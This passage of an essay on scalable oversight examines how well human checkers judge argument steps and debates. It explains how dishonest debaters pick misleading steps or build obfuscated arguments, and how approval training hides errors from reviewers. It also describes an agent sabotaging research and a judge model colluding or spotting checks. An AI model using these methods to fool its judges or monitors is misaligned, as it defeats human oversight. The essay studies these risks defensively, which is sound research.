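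In ordinary use, people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and watch for trouble instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The usage data do not show which errors people caught, so they cannot settle this question.

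Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The increase could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent requests permission for fewer harmful commands.

Reviewers can also miss errors because the approval prompt tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show the code inside. Even a well-rested reviewer would have to open the file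 to judge the request, just as a checker needs the definitions to judge an isolated step.

### What changes when someone cuts an argument into steps

Splitting an argument into steps makes it easier to keep checkers from getting tired. Each task is short, so people can take frequent breaks, and an organiser can share the steps among many checkers. The organiser can also vary the order so that no step always comes last.

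Dividing arguments into single steps can also make errors rare. Suppose ten arguments have 50 steps each, and five of them contain one faulty step each. Half the arguments are faulty, but someone who judges single steps will see only 5 faulty ones in 500, or 1 per cent. Wolfe's visual search experiment used the same two rates, and people missed 7 per cent of targets at the higher rate and 30 per cent at the lower. Misses may not increase as much when people check inferences, but factored evaluation does present them with errors at the low rate that made visual search less reliable. A debate judge is better placed, because an opponent has already disputed the step.

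Single steps may also get less scrutiny because reviewers see them without context. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. The gap must be partly due to people disliking plans without finding errors in them, but it still suggests that people engage more with a proposal when they can see where it leads. Rahman and colleagues found the fewest later bugs in changes of around ten files, and more in both very small and very large ones. They suggest that reviewers of very small changes may lack context, though small changes could differ in other ways.

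### Planted errors and other remedies

If people miss errors because they don't expect any, an organiser can plant errors for them to find. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards which images were planted. The planted images also show which screeners miss too many.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The ordinary task had 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the task also included 50 displays with feedback. Depending on the version, half or all of the added displays contained a T. In an eye-tracking experiment, detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

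The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one, they became no better at finding the other. If the same holds for arguments, planting wrong multiplications would help checkers catch them but would not help with omitted cases or false warrants. Planted errors would then have to resemble the model's real ones, which are hard to imitate and may be of a kind nobody has noticed yet.

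Planted errors also take time to check. When the added displays all contained targets, they raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. If 1 per cent of steps were faulty, reaching 25 per cent would require 32 planted errors for every 100 real steps. It is also unclear whether planting errors works better than adding a second checker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a breast-screening task, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each image.

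Slowing people down is simpler, but may not help them catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried forced delays, pairs of searchers and several other changes. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. Unlike Becker's version, these bursts also increased false alarms.

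Changing the question works better, but not always. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the object most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The rare-target effect disappeared, but it came back in a later study that also asked whether the chosen object was a target. Asking a checker for the most doubtful step in an argument might help similarly, provided someone else decides whether that step is wrong.

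### The missing experiment

No study appears to track how accurately people judge argument steps through a long session. Zhou's students checked ten solutions at about a minute each, and Inglis and Alcock's participants read six short arguments. Accuracy might rise at first, as it did for the programmers looking for silent defects after they saw the results of their first three tasks.

A good experiment would have each person check 200 isolated steps over two hours, using an answer key that experts settled beforehand. The researchers would randomise the order of the steps and give half the participants breaks. They would also independently vary three things: the time allowed per step, the share of faulty steps (say 50 or 2 per cent), and whether participants first saw the source make many mistakes or almost none. Some faulty steps should contain a visible slip and others a missing or false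 warrant, because tiredness may affect people's ability to catch each kind differently. Recording both misses and false alarms would show whether people had lost skill or only become more reluctant to flag errors.

This experiment would be hard to run because it needs so many participants. With 2 per cent of steps faulty, each person would see only four faulty steps, one in each half hour. To detect a rise in misses from 20 per cent in the first half hour to 30 per cent in the last, the researchers would need about 300 people for that condition alone. Large labelling projects could collect some of this evidence more cheaply by showing annotators the same few steps early and late in the day. One such project, Hard2Verify, took more than 500 hours of annotators' work.

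## How errors in single checks add up

Even a well-rested checker sometimes rejects a sound step or accepts a faulty one, and the longer the argument, the more chances there are for either mistake. Under the rule Ought used, rejecting a single step means rejecting the whole argument, so even a small error rate per step can lead to a large error rate for whole arguments.

### One rejected step is enough

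Suppose all 50 steps of an argument are sound, a different person checks each one, and the checkers accept the argument only if every step passes. Each person rejects a sound step 5 per cent of the time, and one person's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The probability that all 50 steps pass is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. To accept the argument 90 per cent of the time, the checkers could reject only about 0.2 per cent of sound steps.

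If one of the 50 steps is faulty and people catch a faulty step 90 per cent of the time, the argument is accepted only when one checker misses the fault and the other 49 raise no false alarm, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. The procedure therefore rejects 99 per cent of these faulty arguments, but it also rejects 92 per cent of the sound ones, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a fault. An acceptance is more informative, because if half of all arguments contain one faulty step, about 90 per cent of the accepted ones are sound. However, the procedure accepts only about 4 arguments in 100.

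Errors by the writer accumulate in the same way. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that if each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. They trace this worry to the philosopher David Hume and ask why mathematicians trust long proofs anyway. Part of their answer is that a claim can have several lines of support. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a single chain of 20 steps fails 64 per cent of the time. If there are instead two separate chains of ten steps, and either would establish the conclusion, both fail only 16 per cent of the time.

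Viteri and DeDeo also modelled belief in real proofs as a network of claims that support one another. Their map of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 142 claims. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only 24 per cent of the time, but the model's average degree of belief in the theorem is 94 per cent. The model describes how confident a person becomes, not whether the theorem is true. Part of the confidence in the steps comes from belief in the conclusion, which resembles belief bias.

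Extra lines of support help only if they can fail separately. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If each paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong could be as high as one in ten.

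### Several checkers for each step

One way to reduce false rejections is to have three people check each step and go with the majority. A sound step then fails only if at least two of them reject it. If each person wrongly rejects a sound step 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The table compares this rule with two others.

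| Rule for each step | Checks per sound step | Sound steps rejected | Faulty steps caught | Sound 50-step arguments accepted | Same, with one faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 | 5% | 90% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.7% | 97% | 70% | 2.0% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 0.8% |
| First verdict to lead by three votes | 3.3 on average | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.1% |

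With three checkers instead of one, the procedure accepts far more sound arguments, but also more than twice as many faulty ones. Three checkers are more likely to catch each faulty step, but a single checker also rejects many faulty arguments by accident, because it raises false alarms on their sound steps. Using three checkers removes most of these accidental rejections.

The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than the number of checkers, as Ought found with its film reviews. If any one of the three checkers could reject a step, they would catch 99.9 per cent of faulty steps but accept only about one sound argument in 2,200.

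The rule in the last row comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead, rather than stopping after a fixed number of votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the wrong verdict wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ). For p = 0.95 and k = 3, that is 1 in 6,860. The rule keeps the total number of votes low because most steps need only three, and the extra votes go to steps on which people disagree.

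The required lead also grows very slowly with the length of the argument. For a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sound argument, a lead of three votes is enough for 50 steps and a lead of six for a million. Length is therefore not a serious obstacle if mistakes are independent.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and a small language model got every one right when each move was decided by a vote among its answers. The researchers had given the model a strategy to follow, so its task was much more mechanical than judging an inference. The method also requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, and human checkers may not meet that condition.

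### When people make the same mistake

A *shared error* is a wrong verdict that many people give on the same step, usually for the same reason. In two of the 1983 syllogism experiments, about two thirds of students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If each checker has a two-in-three chance of being fooled, a majority in a group of three will be fooled 74 per cent of the time, and a majority in a group of eleven 88 per cent of the time.

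An average can hide such steps. Suppose one faulty step in ten is misleading, and people catch 98 per cent of ordinary faulty steps but only 18 per cent of misleading ones. On average, they still catch 90 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three people would catch 97 per cent. Here it catches only 90.7 per cent, and a majority vote of eleven catches 90.1 per cent, because the larger group catches almost every ordinary faulty step but almost no misleading ones.

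Voting doesn't remove false alarms that all the checkers share, either. Suppose the 5 per cent false-rejection rate comes from one sound step in 20 that looks wrong to everybody, perhaps because its notation is unfamiliar. A sound 50-step argument has about an 8 per cent chance of containing no such step, so it is accepted only about 8 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that keeping voters apart does not make them independent, because they can still see the same misleading evidence, use the same concepts or work in the same noisy room. In a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for this, even an enormous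 group is right only about as often as the evidence points to the right answer.

People who check a step in isolation are especially likely to make the same errors, because they all see the same extract. In the proof about d, a hundred people who saw only lines 2 and 3 would have no better chance of finding the error than one person. Giving some of them line 1 would help more than adding checkers. Shared beliefs can also lead checkers to make the same errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves.

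Trusting the most confident checker can make a shared error worse. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, then paired them up and took the more confident partner's answer. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 82 per cent for the better partner to 86. On items that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 27 to 20 per cent, while taking the less confident partner's answer gave 32. People's confidence depended on how popular their answer was, not on whether it was right. Koriat found the same pattern with general knowledge questions, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

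Asking the same person again is a poor substitute for a second checker. When Koriat's participants repeated the task a week later, the correlation between one person's two sets of answers was 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the answers of two different people.

Researchers can measure shared error by counting how often two checkers miss the same faulty step. If each misses 10 per cent of faulty steps and their errors are independent, both should miss 1 per cent. In the example with misleading steps, both miss almost 7 per cent. But a small test may not reveal shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Over the full million moves, if errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two. When the researchers counted every answer, they found many more. Discarding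 answers that were very long or badly formatted, which are signs of confusion, removed some of the overlap.

### Steps chosen to mislead

Suppose 2 per cent of all the steps anyone could write fool nearly everybody, and people judge the rest perfectly. Their average accuracy is then about 98 per cent. A researcher who tests them on 50 random steps will find one misleading step on average, but has a 36 per cent chance of finding none. An arguer who wants to mislead can choose which steps to use, and needs only one misleading step that leads to the desired conclusion. Because the arguer can use that step every time, people's accuracy on the steps that matter is close to zero.

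Better average accuracy makes it harder to find a step that will mislead the judges, but it doesn't establish whether one exists. An arguer who can predict what will fool the judges, and who tries 200 random candidates, has a 98 per cent chance of finding a misleading step. If the judges' average accuracy were 99.99 per cent, the arguer would need about 40,000 candidates for the same chance, which is not many for a computer. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a misleading step is useful to the arguer only if it supports the false claim being argued.

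The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the distribution of questions people normally face from the distribution that debaters put to them after training. People could be wrong on only a small share of the first distribution, while nearly all the questions in the second come from that share. Low average error on ordinary questions therefore does not make a debate safe.

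The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judges on a small fraction of questions. The claim is then accepted only if it would still be supported whichever small fraction of the judges' answers were wrong. One reader replies that the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the attacker could overrule every answer that matters. If so, hardly any claim that depends on the judges would be accepted.

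Misleading steps can also become more common without any intention to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model to win human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Take 1,000 faulty steps in the proportions used earlier, 900 ordinary and 100 misleading, of which reviewers catch 900. Suppose training then removes 95 per cent of the ordinary faults, because reviewers keep penalising them, and none of the misleading ones. Of the 145 faults that remain, reviewers catch about 62. Someone still assuming the old 90 per cent detection rate would conclude from those 62 that about seven had slipped through, when the real number is 83. The model has improved, since reviewers used to miss 100, but the detection rate has fallen to about 43 per cent.

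Successful lies clustered in this way in an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, though the judge was a machine. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels it was right 59 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 89 per cent of the time, but the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect this happened because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could not show the empty space where an 8 would have had ink, just as Ought's opposing experts could not quote an omission.

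An arguer can mislead judges even when they make no mistakes about single steps. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation in which a dishonest debater picks random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result. For example, nobody can object to any one toss in a run of 50 heads. Similarly, if 50 independent assumptions are each 90 per cent likely, a judge may reasonably call every one probable, but the chance that all 50 hold is only 0.5 per cent.

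For adversarial use, researchers should therefore measure accuracy on steps that a capable opponent has selected to fool the judges. According to the post, anyone who trains debaters can see which questions the debaters end up asking, so collecting such steps is feasible. Scoring the judges is harder because many of those questions have no answer key. The solution proposed in the replies is to give some of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time. That would be expensive, and the experts might make the same mistakes as the judges.

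### How many steps to sample

People who cannot check every step can check a random sample. If one of an argument's 50 steps is faulty, a sample of m steps includes it with probability m/50, so a sample of ten misses it 80 per cent of the time. If more steps are faulty, a much smaller sample can have the same chance of including at least one of them.

| Faulty steps among the 50 | Steps to sample for at least a 90% chance of including one |
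|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 25 | 4 |

These figures assume that the checker recognises every faulty step they check. A person who catches only 90 per cent of faulty steps would have to check all 50 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a single fault. If they also wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps, they would raise two or three false alarms. Spot checks are a good way to estimate how many of a model's steps are faulty, but they rarely find the faulty step that ruins a particular argument.

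### Proofs that spread their errors

Spot checks would work much better if a single error showed up in many places, and some arguments can be rewritten so that it does. Suppose an argument consists of 50 equations, one of which is wrong, say 14·14 = 195. A checker tosses a coin for each equation, then adds up the left-hand sides of those that came up heads and, separately, their right-hand sides. The two totals differ whenever the selection includes the wrong equation, which happens half the time, whereas checking one equation at random would find the error only one time in 50. Ten independent selections would all miss it less than once in a thousand times.

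If several equations are wrong, their errors may cancel out, but at least half of the selections still produce a mismatch. For any one wrong equation, the selections form pairs that differ only in whether they include it. Including it changes the difference between the two totals, so the totals can't match for both selections in a pair.

Checking the totals of random selections saves the checker no work if adding them up means reading half the argument. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the arguer writes out a long table of these totals in advance, and the checker looks up a few entries at random. The checker also uses random look-ups to test whether the entries are consistent with each other, since the arguer could otherwise fill in whatever numbers would pass. The simplest tables are extremely long because they have an entry for every possible selection, but more sophisticated ones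 are much shorter.

According to the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, a computer can convert any fully formal proof into a version that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of places, no matter how long the proof is. The new version's length is at most a fixed power of the original's. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any attempted proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check makes the chance of a mistake as small as anyone likes.

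Informal arguments lack this property mainly because their steps do not combine as equations do. Adding two equations gives a new equation that any reader can test, but there is no comparable way to add "the reviewer calls the activists kids" to "the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading" and get a sentence that must be false if either one is. The method also needs an exact rule for what counts as a correct step, but Weber's mathematicians could not agree whether a student's proof may leave out a well-known fact about primes.

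Translating the argument into a formal language such as Lean before checking it doesn't guarantee that the original argument is correct, because the translation can skip the faulty step.

Some errors in ordinary arguments spread to other steps. In the computer-assisted proofs that Viteri and DeDeo mapped, a few claims support hundreds of times as many others as the average claim does, so a mistake in one of them might show up in many places. But a bad inference can also have no visible effect on the rest of the argument. In "4 divides 8·8, therefore 4 divides 8", both statements are true, so no other line will contradict them. And an arguer who wants to hide a false conclusion can put the faulty inference in the last step, which no later line uses.

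## What debate, factored evaluation and process supervision assume

Spot checks will probably miss a faulty inference that an arguer has hidden in the last step. Debate relies on an opponent who has read the whole argument to point it out. Factored evaluation has people check every step, so nobody needs to know where the fault is. In process supervision, people check steps to train a model that will check later ones. A judge who is good enough for one method may not be good enough for another, because they require different kinds of accuracy.

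### How a debate reaches a single step

Here is how a debate about a large change to a program might go, adapted from an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

1. One AI system, Alice, writes the change and claims that it works.
2. The other system, Bob, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. Alice traces the function on that input, line by line.
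4. Bob disputes only one line, which calls a function from a library.
5. Alice cites the library's documentation.
6. Bob replies that production runs a different version of the library.
7. The judge looks up the version and decides who wins.

The person makes one judgement, in line 7, and never has to understand the rest of the change.

Irving and colleagues set rules to keep a debate this narrow. A system that drops its argument and starts another loses. A system can also win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent has made several. The researchers expected some judges to find this unnatural, since a person who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one.

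The debate ends when one system predicts that another statement won't change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may not know what information is missing. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali, who might settle on Bali before hearing that their passport won't arrive in time.

Debate is mainly a way to train models, as the 2026 post *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* stresses. The models learn from winning and losing many debates, and afterwards they can answer questions without debating. People would judge only some of the training debates, and a model trained to predict their verdicts would judge the rest.

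Training averages over many debates, so it can still favour honesty when the judge makes some mistakes. Suppose an honest system can always steer the dispute to a faulty step, and judges recognise every kind of faulty step 60 per cent of the time. The honest system then wins six debates in ten, and training favours honesty. But if judges recognise one particular kind only 30 per cent of the time, a dishonest system can build its arguments on that kind and win seven in ten. Debate therefore needs judges who do better than chance on every kind of step that a dishonest system could use, which high average accuracy does not guarantee.

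### What the complexity result assumes

The hope that one small judgement can settle a huge question comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so if Alice's figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half and counts again, and after ten splits only one number is left. The judge checks Alice's additions and tests whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

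In the general result, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one system proposes an answer x for H to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first system wins on question q when some x makes H accept for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

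The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge H, chosen to suit the problem, who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the systems' own abilities would limit debate, but they do not know whether people are above it.

The theorem holds even for a judge who can follow only three statements at a time, provided the statements can be long enough. Presumably each statement can then include everything needed for the next check. The prime-counting debate works this way, since the judge needs only a range and its claimed count to check the next split, but ordinary arguments often do not. If line 1 of the proof about d came fifty lines before line 3, a judge reading three consecutive statements at a time would not see the conflict between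 the two lines. The opponent would have to notice it and quote line 1 again.

### When neither side can find the fault

Real debaters have limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and finds that a dishonest debater can often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so some step must be faulty, but neither can work out which.

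One example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. No known method can do that in a reasonable time.

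Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and argue both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false, and if A is false, "A" is. Next, replace each claim Q with two new ones, using a fresh statement B:

- if B, then Q;
- if "if B, then Q" is true, then Q.

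If Q is true, both new claims are true, but if Q is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. Each round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest opponent who doesn't know whether A, B and the rest are true cannot tell which one to attack.

Even a perfect judge of single steps would not help when nobody can find the flawed step. If one claim in 1,024 is false and the opponent picks a claim at random, the judge will correctly pass it 1,023 times out of 1,024. The judge also can't reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, because sound arguments can look the same, and a dishonest opponent can always say that a long, sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

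The judge's verdict can depend on small differences in probability. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, in which the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of a final claim was between nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. They noted that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

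A short calculation shows why debate needs such a reliable judge. Suppose each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, a rule that rewards accurate estimates. If the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one gives it 96, the honest debater scores about 0.04 points more than the other if the claim is true and about 3.7 points less if it is false. The judge must be about 98.9 per cent sure of the claim before the honest debater scores higher on average. By comparison, Zhou's students named the right step in 66 to 85 per cent of grade-school solutions.

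Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when a random search would find a flaw in a bad argument, so the argument must be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the questions whose whole proof is short enough to write out and check. Writing out the whole proof is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system can become infeasibly long once every step is simple enough for a person to judge.

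### Estimates in place of objections

Prover-estimator debate is meant to solve this problem without requiring the opponent to find the fault. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person gives a verdict only in the last round. In earlier rounds, Alice earns rewards by predicting how Bob's estimates will change from one round to the next.

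Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither system knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, Bob will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

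The paper proves that a suitable Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward without using vastly more computing power than Alice. The proof requires that each split produce only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

An honest Alice can win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, for some fixed ρ. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

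Proofs are much less stable, because one bad step is usually enough to ruin them. If all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over three levels, there are 1,000 final steps. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ³, so it would be about 64 for ρ = 4 but 1,000 for ρ = 10, which is no better than checking every step. Bob can also defeat a correct but unstable argument by giving its subclaims low probabilities. The method is then safe, because it accepts nothing false, but not useful. The paper suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

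An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's own probability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error. Someone checking one later line of the proof in isolation could easily have missed it.

Practical evidence is only beginning to appear. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first end-to-end trial of the protocol with language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, and they subtitle the work a study of incentive misalignment.

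### Random and systematic errors in the safety case

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human verdict, and its theorems treat that verdict as the truth. Buhl and colleagues consider what is needed if people make mistakes. Their safety case is for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. They imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide each path. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers far more cheaply. For those answers to be mostly true, four things have to hold:

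1. Correct verdicts on single steps lead to correct answers.
2. Judges' random errors even out over the course of training.
3. The systematic errors of human judges stay below some limit.
4. The model that stands in for the judges adds only a limited systematic error of its own.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that some knowledge does not break down into steps. A good researcher may have sound instincts about which project will work but be unable to defend them deductively. It may also be possible to defend false claims convincingly, for instance by shifting definitions between subclaims. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano partly address the problem of claims that are each true but misleading together. In every round, the debaters also say which answer the claims support, so either can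 dispute the inference as well as the premises.

Premise 2 is easier to defend. An error is random if the same judge, or another one, could just as easily have decided the other way. If the honest debater wins 60 per cent of debates, they should win about 600 out of 1,000, give or take 15 or so, which is an unmistakable advantage. If more random errors lower the win rate to 51 per cent, the honest debater's lead falls from 20 percentage points to 2, and detecting it equally clearly takes about 100 times as many debates. Random errors therefore even out only if there are enough verdicts.

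Collecting more verdicts does not reduce systematic errors, so premise 3 sets a limit on them. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring these errors in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They raise three objections themselves: results from mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can verify, people may have biases that researchers don't know about, and it isn't clear how low the limit has to be.

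The answer to the last objection depends on how much damage the remaining errors can do. An agent that takes 10,000 actions and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong will take about ten bad actions. If sabotaging a research project requires fifty, the agent can't do it. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about these errors, because an agent trying to do harm may act badly where judges cannot catch it. They also reset the data centre regularly, so that errors from one session cannot combine with errors from the next.

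Proposals for reducing systematic errors include giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a version of the last idea, in which an attacker can overrule a small share of verdicts. The attacker might overrule whatever was convenient if it could decide case by case, so the protocol freezes a copy of it before the debate and asks the copy about each question separately. The protocol also tests the copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it seldom overrules.

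Someone still has to choose how large that share should be. One suggestion in the replies is to raise it until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would set the share near the highest level at which the system still makes progress, which may be less than the share of questions that people get wrong.

The worry about premise 4 is that the model standing in for the judges might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would test whether the model is capable of such deception, but they don't know whether this approach would work for very capable models. Irving and colleagues had proposed a simpler check, showing the same debate to a person and to the model and comparing their verdicts. This would reveal ordinary inaccuracy, but might not catch a model that can detect when people are checking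 it.

Buhl and colleagues do not think their overall argument is strong with current techniques. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### People as judges of whole debates

Several teams have tested debate with human judges, mostly about long stories. In two experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), one or two rounds of argument did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judges in those experiments could look at the story themselves.

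Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate with judges who could not read the story being debated. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and that debaters could show the judge certified quotations from them. The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. The debaters were people, and the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them.

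*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from model debaters. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 versions and used the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a tool marked the quotations that appeared in the story. The team kept 21 of its original 30 human judges, selecting them for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

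| What the judge saw | Human judges right | Model judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges gave 953 verdicts across debate and consultancy in the final test, and 161 (17 per cent) were wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for these cases. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing quotations badly. In consultancy, it was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from the consultant. Some errors came from inattention.

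Barnes and Christiano also had trouble with inattentive judges. The online workers they recruited gave poor verdicts, partly because of weak critical reasoning, so the team added a screening test. To pass, workers had to get all five reasoning questions right, to show that they read carefully, and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would still find the debates hard.

In Khan's debates, judges were more often right when they were more confident. They were right 94 per cent of the time on the 65 per cent of questions where they were at least 75 per cent confident. If overall accuracy was 88 per cent, they were right about 77 per cent of the time on the rest. An overseer could set aside the less certain cases, provided judges are equally well calibrated against an opponent trained to mislead them.

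None of these results measures how well people judge a single disputed step. The judges saw the full debate and could decide based on the quotations as a whole. They also lacked information that the debaters had, so debate may have helped partly by telling them what the story says rather than by improving how they judge arguments. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater without a quotation tool could invent a different story.

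### Models as judges

Several recent experiments use a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. They are cheaper to run and can include training, but they provide little evidence about human error.

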